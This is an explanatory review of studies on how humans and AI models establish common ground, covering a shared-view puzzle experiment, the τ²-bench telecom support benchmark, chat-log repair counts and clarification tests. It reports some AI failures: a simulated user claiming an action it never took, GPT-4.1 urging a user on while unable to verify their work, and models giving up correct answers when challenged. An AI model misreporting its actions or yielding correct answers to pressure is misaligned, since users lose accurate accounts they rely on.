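In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images. The Worker now had 24 patterned pieces, some similar, and again had to arrange four in a pattern that only the Helper could see. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more with the same pieces in different arrangements.

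The person was the Worker in half the pairs and the Helper in the other half. Half the pairs in each arrangement had a shared view, which made four groups of ten. The partners typed their messages. In pairs with a shared view, the software sent the Helper a picture of the Worker's area whenever the Worker sent a message. This made their access less unequal, but the Helper still never saw the full set of pieces, and the Worker never saw the target.

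Pairs with a shared view were more likely to reproduce the pattern exactly than pairs without one (chi-squared = 11.57, p < 0.001). If the view made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The test accounted for each pair solving several puzzles. The shared view very probably helped, but the test doesn't measure how much.

The result also combines pairs in which GPT-4.1 gave the instructions with pairs in which it was the Worker. When it was the Worker, the shared view gave more information to the person, not the model. The experiment is good evidence that pairs do better when whoever gives the instructions can see the work. It is weaker evidence about an assistant guiding a user, because only 20 of the pairs worked that way.

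The experiment may also have underestimated how much a shared view helps, because the Helper got still pictures instead of live video. In the 2013 experiments, still images slowed people down considerably, but mostly when the software had also rotated the Helper's picture. When the two views matched, the advantage of live video was a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 0.89 when they didn't. Poelitz and colleagues didn't rotate the pictures, so live video might have helped their pairs only a little more.

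A shared view didn't always keep the model from repeating a mistake. In one pair with a shared view, the person saw the model place a cream piece with horizontal lines and told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person saw the model make the same mistake with that piece and had to give the same correction. Neither group became significantly more accurate over the four puzzles.

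### Less checking without a view

Based on the earlier experiments, Poelitz and colleagues expected pairs without a shared view to talk more, but they found no significant difference in word count (p = 0.65). People playing the Worker typed brief replies such as "ok done" even when the model couldn't see what they had done.

People playing the Helper made some effort to compensate. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it referred to pieces by identification numbers from the software, and people began using these numbers too, though they had to remember them or ask the model to list them. A message such as "put ID0 on 0,0" is short but precise, so word counts probably understate how carefully some people were communicating.

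The researchers also used another model, GPT-5.2, to label each message by its purpose. They expected more clarifications and repairs without a shared view, but found fewer, both from GPT-4.1 as the Worker and from the people instructing it. The people made fewer repairs because they couldn't see the mistakes. In the earlier experiments, a human Worker would have made up for this by telling the Helper more.

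GPT-4.1 reported what it had done, but its reports were often uninformative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up study of the pairs without a view, notes that the model sometimes just repeated the Helper's ambiguous description. Suppose there are two cream pieces with lines, and the Helper asks for "the cream piece with lines". If the model replies that it has placed the cream piece with lines, the Helper can't tell which one it chose. Repeating a description can expose a mishearing, but here the words had come through correctly, and the doubt was about which piece they meant.

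A reply such as "I chose the one with thin lines, but there is another with thick lines" would have given the Helper a reason to check. Only the Worker could have mentioned the second piece, since the Helper couldn't see the other pieces. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* notes that the model rarely expressed uncertainty.

The researchers tested the fall in clarifications and repairs with a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. With ten people in each group, the test statistic can't exceed 100, but the reported values are 612.5 for the model and 433 for the people. The researchers must have counted several observations from each pair as if they were independent, which makes the result seem more certain than it is.

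It is also hard to tell how much of the difference from the earlier experiments was due to the model. Gergle and colleagues' pairs spoke, whereas these pairs typed, which makes extra checking more work for people. The new puzzle also had three times as many pieces to choose from. Poelitz and colleagues ran no human pairs, so they can't separate these explanations. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) did include human pairs. One partner described pictures of baskets by text chat and the other identified them, with people and models in every combination of roles. Using the same combinations for the puzzle would show whether two people typing also check less when they lose the view.

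### "Is that right?"

In one exchange, GPT-4.1 was the Helper without a shared view. It told the person to put a beige piece with a criss-cross diamond pattern in the top right corner, next to a pink spiral piece. The person asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see their progress, but in the same message it told them to place the next piece, a light pink one with wavy lines.

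Unlike the copier, GPT-4.1 received the question and replied that it couldn't check the person's work, so the person knew that nobody had confirmed the piece was right.

The model's next instruction, like a new display on the copier, implied that the person could carry on, which could have hidden a mistake. The model described where the next piece went relative to the pink spiral, not the beige piece the person was unsure about, so the person could still have followed the instruction easily if the beige piece was wrong. The copier user who loaded one page of three had a similar problem, because each later step seemed to work.

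GPT-4.1 couldn't answer immediately because it lacked a shared view, but it could have asked the person to describe the piece they had placed and compared the description with the target pattern. It could also have asked what "that" meant, since the person may have been questioning the instruction rather than their own choice. GPT-4.1 was able to ask such questions and use the answers, so its failure to ask was a separate problem from its lack of a view.

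Poelitz and colleagues write, without giving a count, that the model often failed to clarify things even when people asked. They suggest that people gradually stopped asking because it didn't help. If so, an unhelpful answer left one mistake uncorrected and also made the person less likely to mention the next one.

The researchers limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and note that other models or prompts might produce different behaviour. A newer model might well ask for a description of the beige piece. Instructing GPT-4.1 to ask for one whenever the user is unsure might also have changed its reply, but the study didn't compare prompts.

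## Simulated phone support where only the user can touch the device

In telephone support, only the caller can look at the faulty device, so the person helping relies on questions like the one GPT-4.1 failed to ask about the beige piece. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can give this kind of support. Most of the team worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

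τ²-bench is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and it involves no human participants. One language model is the assistant, another plays the customer, and a program stands in for the phone. Its telecom tasks resemble the copier's: a user wants to get a device working, and someone has written down the right steps in advance.

### What each side can observe and do

*Dual control* means that both the assistant and the user can act on the thing they are trying to fix. In Sierra's earlier benchmark, τ-bench, only the assistant could act, and the simulated customer supplied information, such as which order to return. In the telecom tasks, each side has its own tools, commands that read or change something.

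| | Assistant | User |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | The carrier's records, such as bills, data use and whether the line is suspended (7 tools) | The phone, such as its status bar, SIM card and connection speed (15 tools) |
| Can change | The customer's account, for instance by adding data or lifting a suspension (6 tools) | The phone, for instance by turning off airplane mode or restarting it (15 tools) |

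Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several parties act on a shared state and each observes only part of it. Here the state consists of the carrier's records, the phone's settings and the history of the interaction. On each turn, one party either uses a tool, whose result only that party sees, or sends a message to the other party. The assistant has no tool for reading the phone's settings, so it can learn about them only from the user's messages.

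Unlike the copier's program, the assistant has the user's words but no readings from the device. Its manual lists every check and fix the user can carry out, so the assistant can ask the user for a reading whenever it needs one.

### Tasks made from small faults

The researchers built the tasks from 15 groups of small faults. Each fault comes with commands that create it, commands that fix it, and a test of whether the fix worked. For example, one command turns on airplane mode, another turns it off, and the test checks whether the phone has service.

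A program combined these faults, taking no more than one from each group. It then checked that the listed fixes solved the whole problem and that every one was needed. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose 114 with two to nine faults each. The simulated customers complain of having no service, slow or missing mobile data, or trouble sending picture messages.

An assistant succeeds if the phone and the account pass the tests at the end. The user's statement that everything works doesn't count, and neither does a good explanation. The scoring program can run these tests because it has access to both the user's side and the assistant's, as Suchman did when she filled in all four columns.

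### One support call

In a conversation that Barres and colleagues print, the customer is John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The program has turned on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card, which identifies the customer to the network. The assistant asks for his phone number and looks up his account, which is active. It gets everything else from his messages:

| What the assistant asked for | What the phone showed the user | What the user reported |
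|---|---|---|
| Whether airplane mode was on, and whether there were signal bars or a network name | Airplane mode on, SIM card invalid, no service, and seven other readings | Airplane mode was on, with no signal bars or network name |
| Turn off airplane mode and check the connection | Airplane mode off, no signal | Airplane mode was off, but there was still no signal |
| Check the SIM card | SIM card invalid or not recognised | The card was invalid or not recognised |
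| Take out the SIM card and put it back | Card reseated, excellent signal | Full signal, so the problem seemed to be solved |

The first reading already showed the second fault, but the user didn't mention it because the assistant had asked about other things. The omission did no harm because the assistant asked about the SIM card two steps later. An assistant doing the same task with direct control of the phone received the full reading at once, but still used the same four phone commands in the same order.

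The manual explains what to do if the SIM card is missing, locked or active, but the phone reported it as "invalid". The assistant still suggested reseating the card, probably because the manual lists a badly seated card as a common cause of lost service. Suchman argued that somebody always has to fit a plan to the circumstances, and in this case the assistant did.

A wrong report could have sent the assistant down a garden path. If the user had misread the screen and reported that airplane mode was off, the assistant would probably have moved on to the SIM card, then the network settings and the possibility of a suspended line. Each step would have made sense given the report, but the phone would have stayed in airplane mode. To recover, the assistant would have had to doubt an answer from several turns earlier.

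The user could also have reported an action without taking it. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), a study of simulated users, a user played by the model Gemma-26B reported that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the command. The phone stayed in airplane mode, but the run still counted as a success.

Asking the user to check is therefore an imperfect substitute for a sensor. It takes a turn of conversation, and the answer may cover only what the assistant asked about. It also fails if the user looks in the wrong place. A second question can expose some of these mistakes. The phone's status bar displays "Airplane Mode" whenever the setting is on, so the assistant could have checked the earlier answer by asking the user to read out the whole bar.

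### Acting alone and guiding a user

To measure how much harder it is to work through a user, Barres and colleagues also gave assistants all the tools, including those for the phone. They ran this comparison with two OpenAI models:

| Model | Success with full control | Success through a user | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | about 67% | 42% | 25 points |

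(The paper's text gives the drops and the scores through a user. The scores with full control follow by addition.)

These drops include more than the effect of not seeing the phone. With full control, the assistant also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it. It didn't have to explain anything, and there was no simulated user to make mistakes. A comparison would isolate the effect of access better if the user still made all the changes but the assistant received the phone's readings directly.

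Both models also failed often when they had full control, so the lack of access was only part of their difficulty. In a third arrangement, the researchers gave the assistant the correct steps to guide the user through. Both models, especially o4-mini, did better this way than when they had to work out the steps themselves. When working through a user, the models almost never completed tasks that needed more than seven actions. With full control, they also succeeded less often on these tasks than on shorter ones.

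### Scores in 2026

Newer models have almost eliminated these failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives a score of 98.0% on the telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the user. In November 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent ranking, scored 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. A score of 99.1% means failing one task in 114. Full control could raise that score by less than one point, so the gap on this test has closed for the best models.

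Some of the top scorers are small models, which suggests that the test no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. The tasks have been public since June 2025, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar ones. Scores also vary with the set-up. *XYEval* (2026), a study of how assistants respond to bad advice, recorded 87.7% for GPT-5.5 on the ordinary telecom tasks.

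Sierra released a successor, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026. Sierra says it corrects errors in the older tasks and adds two harder tests. One is a set of banking tasks in which the assistant has to find the right procedure among 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. These tasks mainly test whether the assistant understands a company's rules.

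The other new test, τ-Voice, is more directly relevant to access because it makes the user's reports harder to hear correctly. The simulated customer speaks, sometimes with an accent, over a poor line or from a noisy café. Voice assistants completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions, compared with about 85% for text models that reason before replying. If the assistant mishears one letter of a name or email address, it may not be able to identify the customer, and the rest of the call fails. By May, Barres wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models that don't reason first, which had scored about 54%.

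Open Source For You's *Sierra Open-Sources Hyper-τ-Bench for AI Agent Building* describes Sierra's most recent benchmark, which tests whether a model can build a customer-service agent instead of acting as one.

### A user who always finds the right setting

The high telecom scores show that current models can choose a useful check, interpret the answer and decide what to do next. But the simulated user is unusually easy to help, because its instructions forbid it to make up a reading, use a tool unless the assistant asks, or do several things at once.

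Each check is also a single command that always finds the right setting, so the simulated user never has to search for it. Yet according to Sierra's announcement of *τ²-bench*, an assistant can't just tell someone to turn on data roaming; it also has to make sure they can find their way around the phone's settings. Suchman's users had to search a long time for the document cover, and a command that closed it would have spared them that search.

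Barres and colleagues tried to vary the simulated users' skill. One character is a 64-year-old retired librarian who doesn't understand technical terms such as "APN" (a network setting) and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos. Another is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions. Assistants generally did better with the administrator than with the librarian, but they did no better with a user that had no character description than with the librarian. The model playing the librarian also still had a command that checked the APN settings correctly. The results may therefore reflect how the description changed the conversation more than any lack of skill.

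The researchers acknowledge that they didn't explicitly model the gap between experts and novices. *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a later dual-control benchmark, does vary the user's expertise.

### Simulated users compared with people

Barres and colleagues had people review 50 telecom conversations for mistakes by the simulated user. The reviewers found mistakes in eight (16%), all of which involved ending the conversation too early, and three of these prevented the assistant from completing the task. The error rates in the retail and airline tasks were much higher, at 40% and 47%. But the reviewers were checking whether the simulated user followed its instructions and used its tools correctly, so they would have counted changing the wrong setting as a mistake, even though real callers do this.

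Two studies have replaced the simulated user with people, both on the older τ-bench tasks. In one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. Simulated users also gave more details in each message, so the assistant had less to ask about.

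Simulated users can make an assistant look worse than it is, as well as better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. It also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). As with the simulated patients, no fixed correction would turn a simulated score into a prediction about people.

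Neither study included the telecom tasks. The participants only had to describe what they wanted, whereas a telecom customer also has to operate a phone and report what it shows. That gives people more ways to make mistakes, so a telecom score could overstate success with real callers by more than the airline and retail scores do. Testing this would require an experiment with real people and real phones.

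The assistant's score also depends on which model plays the user. In *UserProxyBench*, GPT-5.5's average ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across simulated users. In 39.7% of all telecom runs, the assistant passed even though the simulated user had broken the study's rules for faithful behaviour. The most common violation across the tasks was revealing information too early, which barely affected the assistant's score. A pass therefore doesn't show that the assistant had to ask for the information it used.

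### Bad advice and undone work

Some researchers have made the simulated users less helpful. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), assistants generally did worse when users went off topic, grew impatient or asked for services that didn't exist.

*XYEval* is closer to the copier users' difficulties, because its simulated users suggest misleading solutions. On the telecom tasks, the results varied widely:

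| Model | Ordinary telecom tasks | With misleading suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.1% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 94.7% |

Three of the five models were almost unaffected, but on the airline tasks all five fell from 84–90% to 42–64%. The scoring may explain part of the difference. A telecom assistant that follows a bad suggestion can still recover, because the scoring checks only specific conditions at the end. In the airline tasks, the final database has to match the correct result exactly, so one unnecessary change to a booking can fail the task.

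Even a state the assistant can read causes trouble if nothing prompts it to check again. In *Global Coherence* (2026), researchers secretly reversed a change the assistant had made to the customer's account. The assistant, a GPT-6 model, never completed the task because it treated the work as done. Checking the account against the carrier's rules before each change raised the success rate only to 7%. When a monitoring program sent a single notice that the change no longer held, the assistant redid it in all 15 runs.

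The copier's program kept rereading the machine's state, so it would have detected a reversal like this if its sensors had registered the change. The GPT-6 assistant could have reread the account with its own tools, but it relied on the earlier result.

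## Who repairs misunderstandings in logged conversations

That GPT-6 assistant corrected its mistake only after a monitoring program sent it a notice. People who use ordinary chat assistants rarely have such a program, so they have to notice misunderstandings and point them out themselves. Logs of real conversations give some idea of how often they do.

### Counting repairs in chat logs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied two collections of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. One came from WildChat, whose users agreed to make their conversations public in exchange for free access, and the other from Bing Chat, a commercial service with millions of users. The researchers compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of typed dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel, in which a second person played the assistant.

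GPT-4o-mini labelled each message by its role in grounding. Some messages address a misunderstanding, some try to settle a doubt before it causes trouble, and others move the conversation forward:

| Purpose | Act | Example | Chat logs | Human dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address a misunderstanding | Repair | "I meant JavaScript" | 18% of user turns | 3% of user turns |
| | Reformulate | The user rewords the same request | 5% of user turns | 4% of user turns |
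| | Restart | The user tries again in a new session within 30 minutes | 10.7% of sessions (WildChat only) | Not measured |
| Settle a doubt | Clarify | "What did you mean by that?" | 6% of user turns, 2% of assistant turns | 3% of user turns, 2% of assistant turns |
| | Overrespond | The reply includes far more than the user asked for | 45% of assistant turns | 5% of assistant turns |
| Move forward | Follow up | "Can you make it longer?" | Users 15.6 times as often as assistants | Users 1.7 times as often as assistants |

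(Two more labels cover acknowledgements and ordinary next turns.)

Users did most of the repair in the chat logs, as they did at the copier. Repairs and reformulations make up 23% of users' turns in the logs and 7% in the human dialogues. The paper divides the 23% into 18% repairs and 5% reformulations, but it may have swapped these two figures, which wouldn't affect the total, because it also describes the restart rate of 10.7% as higher than the repair rate.

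According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. The models clarified in 2% of turns, about as often as people playing the assistant.

The contrast in follow-ups is more informative. The people checking the labels often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. A human assistant's question about which part of town a hotel should be in could count as either, and it prevents a misunderstanding either way. But hotel bookings require a predictable set of details, whereas WildChat's users asked for anything from cover letters to computer code, so part of the gap may come from the tasks.

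Trouble also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns addressed a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the next did too was 30%. A failed first repair or a request that was difficult from the start could cause this.

The labels themselves are somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked them against human judgements on only 108 messages, and just seven of these were clarifications.

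### A test of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, to test whether assistants ask when they should. They trained a small language model to predict, from a user's message alone, what the user would do after the assistant's reply. They selected 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, favouring those for which the model's prediction was confident and correct.

If the user had gone on to repair or clarify something, the assistant was supposed to ask a *clarifying question* before answering, to settle what the user meant or what their circumstances were. One message that called for this was "I need to remove a heart", where the user didn't say what kind of heart. If the user had gone on to ask for more, the assistant was supposed to offer a follow-up. Otherwise it only had to answer.

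Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average. In the test set, 139 of the 578 messages needed no question or follow-up, so a program that never provided either would have scored 24%. When a message did call for a question or follow-up, the models provided one about 2% of the time.

However, what a user did next is imperfect evidence of what the assistant should have done. "What causes tailbone pain?" is another message that supposedly called for a clarifying question, but the assistant could reasonably answer with a short list of causes and let the user say which one seemed to fit.

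The researchers also used their prediction model to decide when to add an instruction to ask. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 54%. But the prediction model had an advantage because a model trained the same way had selected the test messages. On ordinary WildChat messages, it scored only 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Misunderstandings that nobody mentions

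Counting repairs leaves out the misunderstandings that users never noticed or didn't bother to mention. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for these in 100,000 English WildChat conversations, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. It found that something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

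One common type of misunderstanding is the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the one the user had in mind, but the reply is plausible enough that neither side mentions the difference. The copier user who loaded one page of three was in much the same position. Silent mismatches were especially common in creative writing, where a story can be good without being the one the user wanted.

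The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the assistant. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible. Some people who left after one reply may also have been satisfied with an answer that Claude judged a failure.

Another type resembles the copier's loop. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same categories, describes a user repeatedly asking or correcting while the AI produces much the same output. Potts and Sudhof did not find this pattern often.

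The WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of replies that went ahead without needed clarification fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, though Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that tagged such problems. The share of replies that delivered too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

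Potts and Sudhof add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. This was almost inevitable, because each exchange ended with the new model's reply and no user could complain about it.

### Do newer models ask more?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested this directly. They started with 250 real requests that included all the necessary information, then made two vaguer versions of each. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications lost the word "summarize" in one version and became "Help me work on this article" in the other. The table gives the share of requests on which each model asked a question before answering:

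| Model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with an instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Some of the vague requests hardly needed clarifying. If someone wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications, a model can safely guess that they want a summary. But "Help me work on this article" could mean translating, shortening or correcting it, and the three leading models still rarely responded with a question.

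Telling Qwen to ask clarifying questions made it ask more often, but it asked about as often when the request was complete as when it was vague. Training taught it to tell the two apart, at least on this test. Details were removed from the training and test requests in the same way, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the editing. On a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, the trained model asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. These tests also used a simulated user, which revealed a missing detail whenever a question matched it.

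Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably help either. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which uses ambiguous programming tasks, nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the task required, and reasoning before answering did not make them ask more. Reasoning seemed to help them work out the consequences of an interpretation they had already chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than most, but many were not about the important ambiguities.

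Programming provides a counterexample, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

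Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Interruptions also don't include corrections users make after Claude has finished, so the comparison doesn't establish who does more repair. Still, an assistant about to change someone's files has more reason to ask than one only writing a reply, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

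### What happens when users object

If assistants rarely ask questions, repair depends largely on how they respond to corrections. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue that ChatGPT can take part in repair without understanding what went wrong, because the user directs the repair. They tested this in their own conversations with GPT-3.5.

In one, they wrote that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The chatbot assumed the violin had broken and didn't ask which object they meant. They then tried several corrections. When they said they had meant the bottle, not the violin, it correctly described a violin falling on a bottle. When they said only that "the other thing" had broken and left small pieces of glass, it identified this as the bottle but said that someone had dropped it.

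In another conversation, the chatbot wrongly said that 9791 was not prime. When the user asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and said the number was prime. When the user asked whether it was sure now, it went back to saying the number was not prime.

These examples support the claim that the user did much of the repair. The user had to know that something was wrong, and whether the correction worked depended partly on its wording. The examples are weaker evidence that the model understood nothing, because working out that "the other thing" was the bottle required combining the correction with the first message, and people also sometimes get one detail right and another wrong. Pütz and Esposito chose the examples to illustrate their theory, so the examples can't show how often such failures happen.

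Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested corrections on a much larger scale. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems with an answer and 2,600 without one. One of the impossible problems involved rows with minus six crayons in each. The researchers objected to each reply by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the specific answer was correct, or suggesting 36, which was never the right answer.

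The models had quite different weaknesses:

- GPT-4o kept between 72% and 77% of its wrong answers, whichever objection it received. It also had no tendency to adopt 36.
- A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected about half of its wrong answers to impossible problems, but it also gave up between 31% and 43% of its right answers to solvable ones.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers to solvable problems. On impossible problems it had got wrong, it corrected itself between 34% and 46% of the time when the user only expressed doubt. When the user suggested 36, this fell to 13%, and 39% of its replies contained a new wrong answer.

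Like "Huh?" in conversation, "Are you sure?" leaves the speaker to find their own mistake. A good response is to recheck the work and keep the answer unless that turns up a mistake. By that standard, GPT-4o conceded too little and the DeepSeek model too much. An objection that proposed an answer was often worse than a vague one, because the proposed answer was wrong and the model could accept it.

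Some replies made repair easier. By the researchers' estimate, Claude mentioned that something was wrong in about 70% of its incorrect answers to impossible problems, and GPT-4o did so in about 60%. Users who read such a remark have a better idea of what to question, even if the model answers anyway.

Maths problems are convenient for this kind of test because they have clear right answers. But in many everyday misunderstandings, the user is the authority on what they meant. A model may be right to stick to its answer to a sum, but it is wrong to keep assuming the user meant the violin after the user has said that the bottle broke.

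### People leave requests unanswered too

Human helpers aren't always responsive either. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) studied online chats in which volunteers helped people with Ubuntu, a free operating system. As in the phone support tasks, the helpers couldn't see the other person's computer.

In a close analysis of 70 conversations, people explicitly asked for a repair 111 times, for example by saying that they didn't know a term. The other person gave no clarification after 28 of these requests, about a quarter. This happened with 31% of requests in conversations that made no progress and 23% in the rest, a difference of about three requests, which is weak evidence that the missing clarifications made the conversations fail.

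Helpers also assumed knowledge that the other person didn't have. One told a user to type a command called "cd" and said it should be easy, but the user had to ask what to type. In another conversation, a user thought the word "try" in a suggestion was part of the command and typed it in. This produced an error message that there was no command called "try". Anyone who thought about where that word had come from could have spotted the misunderstanding, but GPT-4o missed it when the researchers asked it to explain the problem.

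It is therefore unfair to measure an assistant against a person who always notices trouble and responds to it. The human annotators often disagreed about where the trouble in these chats was, even though they could read the complete conversations.

### Being asked makes people check less

Asking users more clarifying questions, which seems an obvious remedy, also changes what they do with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each make three everyday decisions with the help of a chat assistant. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences for each decision. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance, and two of the three answers each person received broke one of the task's stated requirements.

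In one task, participants needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. If they did, a faulty answer would recommend a lock they could install themselves but that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
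| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people feel better understood, and they checked less, although their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly. They accepted both correct and faulty answers more often, by similar amounts. They identified the planted mistake less often, in 30% of faulty answers compared with 38%, but this difference could be due to chance.

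Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant didn't ask questions, it had to pick people's preferences at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11% when the assistant had asked questions.

Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% of the assistant's faulty answers went through unchanged when the mistake was in a part it had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Taste doesn't explain this difference. Someone who sees "you can install it yourself" has good evidence that the assistant used their answer, but not that it checked the delivery date. Even so, people seem to have treated the whole subject of installation as settled. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from the exchange itself or from reading an answer that suited the person,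 because the two always went together.

The participants' decisions about locks and flats also wouldn't affect them, so they might check more carefully when the consequences are real.

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes some of the user's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule is to multiply the chance of a wrong guess by the harm that asking would avoid, and to ask when the result outweighs the time the question would take.

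The following numbers are invented for illustration. A user tells an assistant to cancel "my Friday meeting", and the calendar shows two meetings that day. The assistant estimates a 20% chance that its best guess is wrong. Cancelling the wrong meeting would cost the user 15 minutes of apologising and rescheduling, while answering a question would take half a minute:

Expected cost of guessing: 0.20 × 15 minutes = 3 minutes

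Cost of asking: 0.5 minutes

Asking saves two and a half minutes on average, provided that the answer settles which meeting the user meant. With these figures, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 0.5 ÷ 15, or about 3.3%. If the assistant were only drafting a cancellation for the user to approve, a wrong guess might waste just one minute. Guessing would then waste 0.2 minutes on average, so the assistant should write the draft without asking.

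The calculation can also include the user's tendency to check less after being asked a question. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cancellation contains some other mistake, which would also lose the user 15 minutes, and that being asked makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to miss it, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. This adds 0.10 × 0.13 × 15, or about 0.2 minutes, to the expected time lost by asking, which still leaves the question well worth asking.

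When a wrong guess could do serious harm, even a small chance of one justifies a question. Asking someone with a terrible headache whether it came on suddenly takes a few seconds, and guessing wrong could be fatal.

Zhang and colleagues' training method uses a similar trade-off. It rewards the model for covering the missing information in its final answer and subtracts a fixed penalty for each turn of the conversation. But every missing detail counts equally, so asking about a drug allergy would add no more reward than asking about the format of the answer. A model trained this way may learn to ask efficiently without learning which mistakes matter most.

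### Differences the assistant has no reason to suspect

The rule also depends on the assistant's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the user in the example keeps a second calendar that the assistant can't read, and the one it can read shows a single meeting on Friday. The assistant now puts the chance of a wrong guess at 1%, which is below the 3.3% threshold, so it cancels the meeting without asking.

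The assistant's arithmetic is correct, but the user may have meant a meeting on the other calendar. The request and the visible calendar would look the same if there were no second calendar, just as the copier's sensors registered the same thing for a one-page letter and the first page of a report. The assistant can't ask which calendar the user means unless something suggests that there might be another one. GPT-4.1 was in an easier position in the puzzle experiment because the user's "is that right?" signalled a doubt that it could have asked about.

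Knowledge about users in general can give the assistant a reason, which it otherwise lacks, to suspect that its guess is wrong. If the developers found that 5% of such requests referred to a meeting on a calendar the assistant couldn't read, the chance of a wrong guess would be above the threshold, and the assistant should ask everyone. But 95% of those people would be answering a question they didn't need. This approach also has the same limitation as the copier's form, since it only works for differences that somebody has already discovered.

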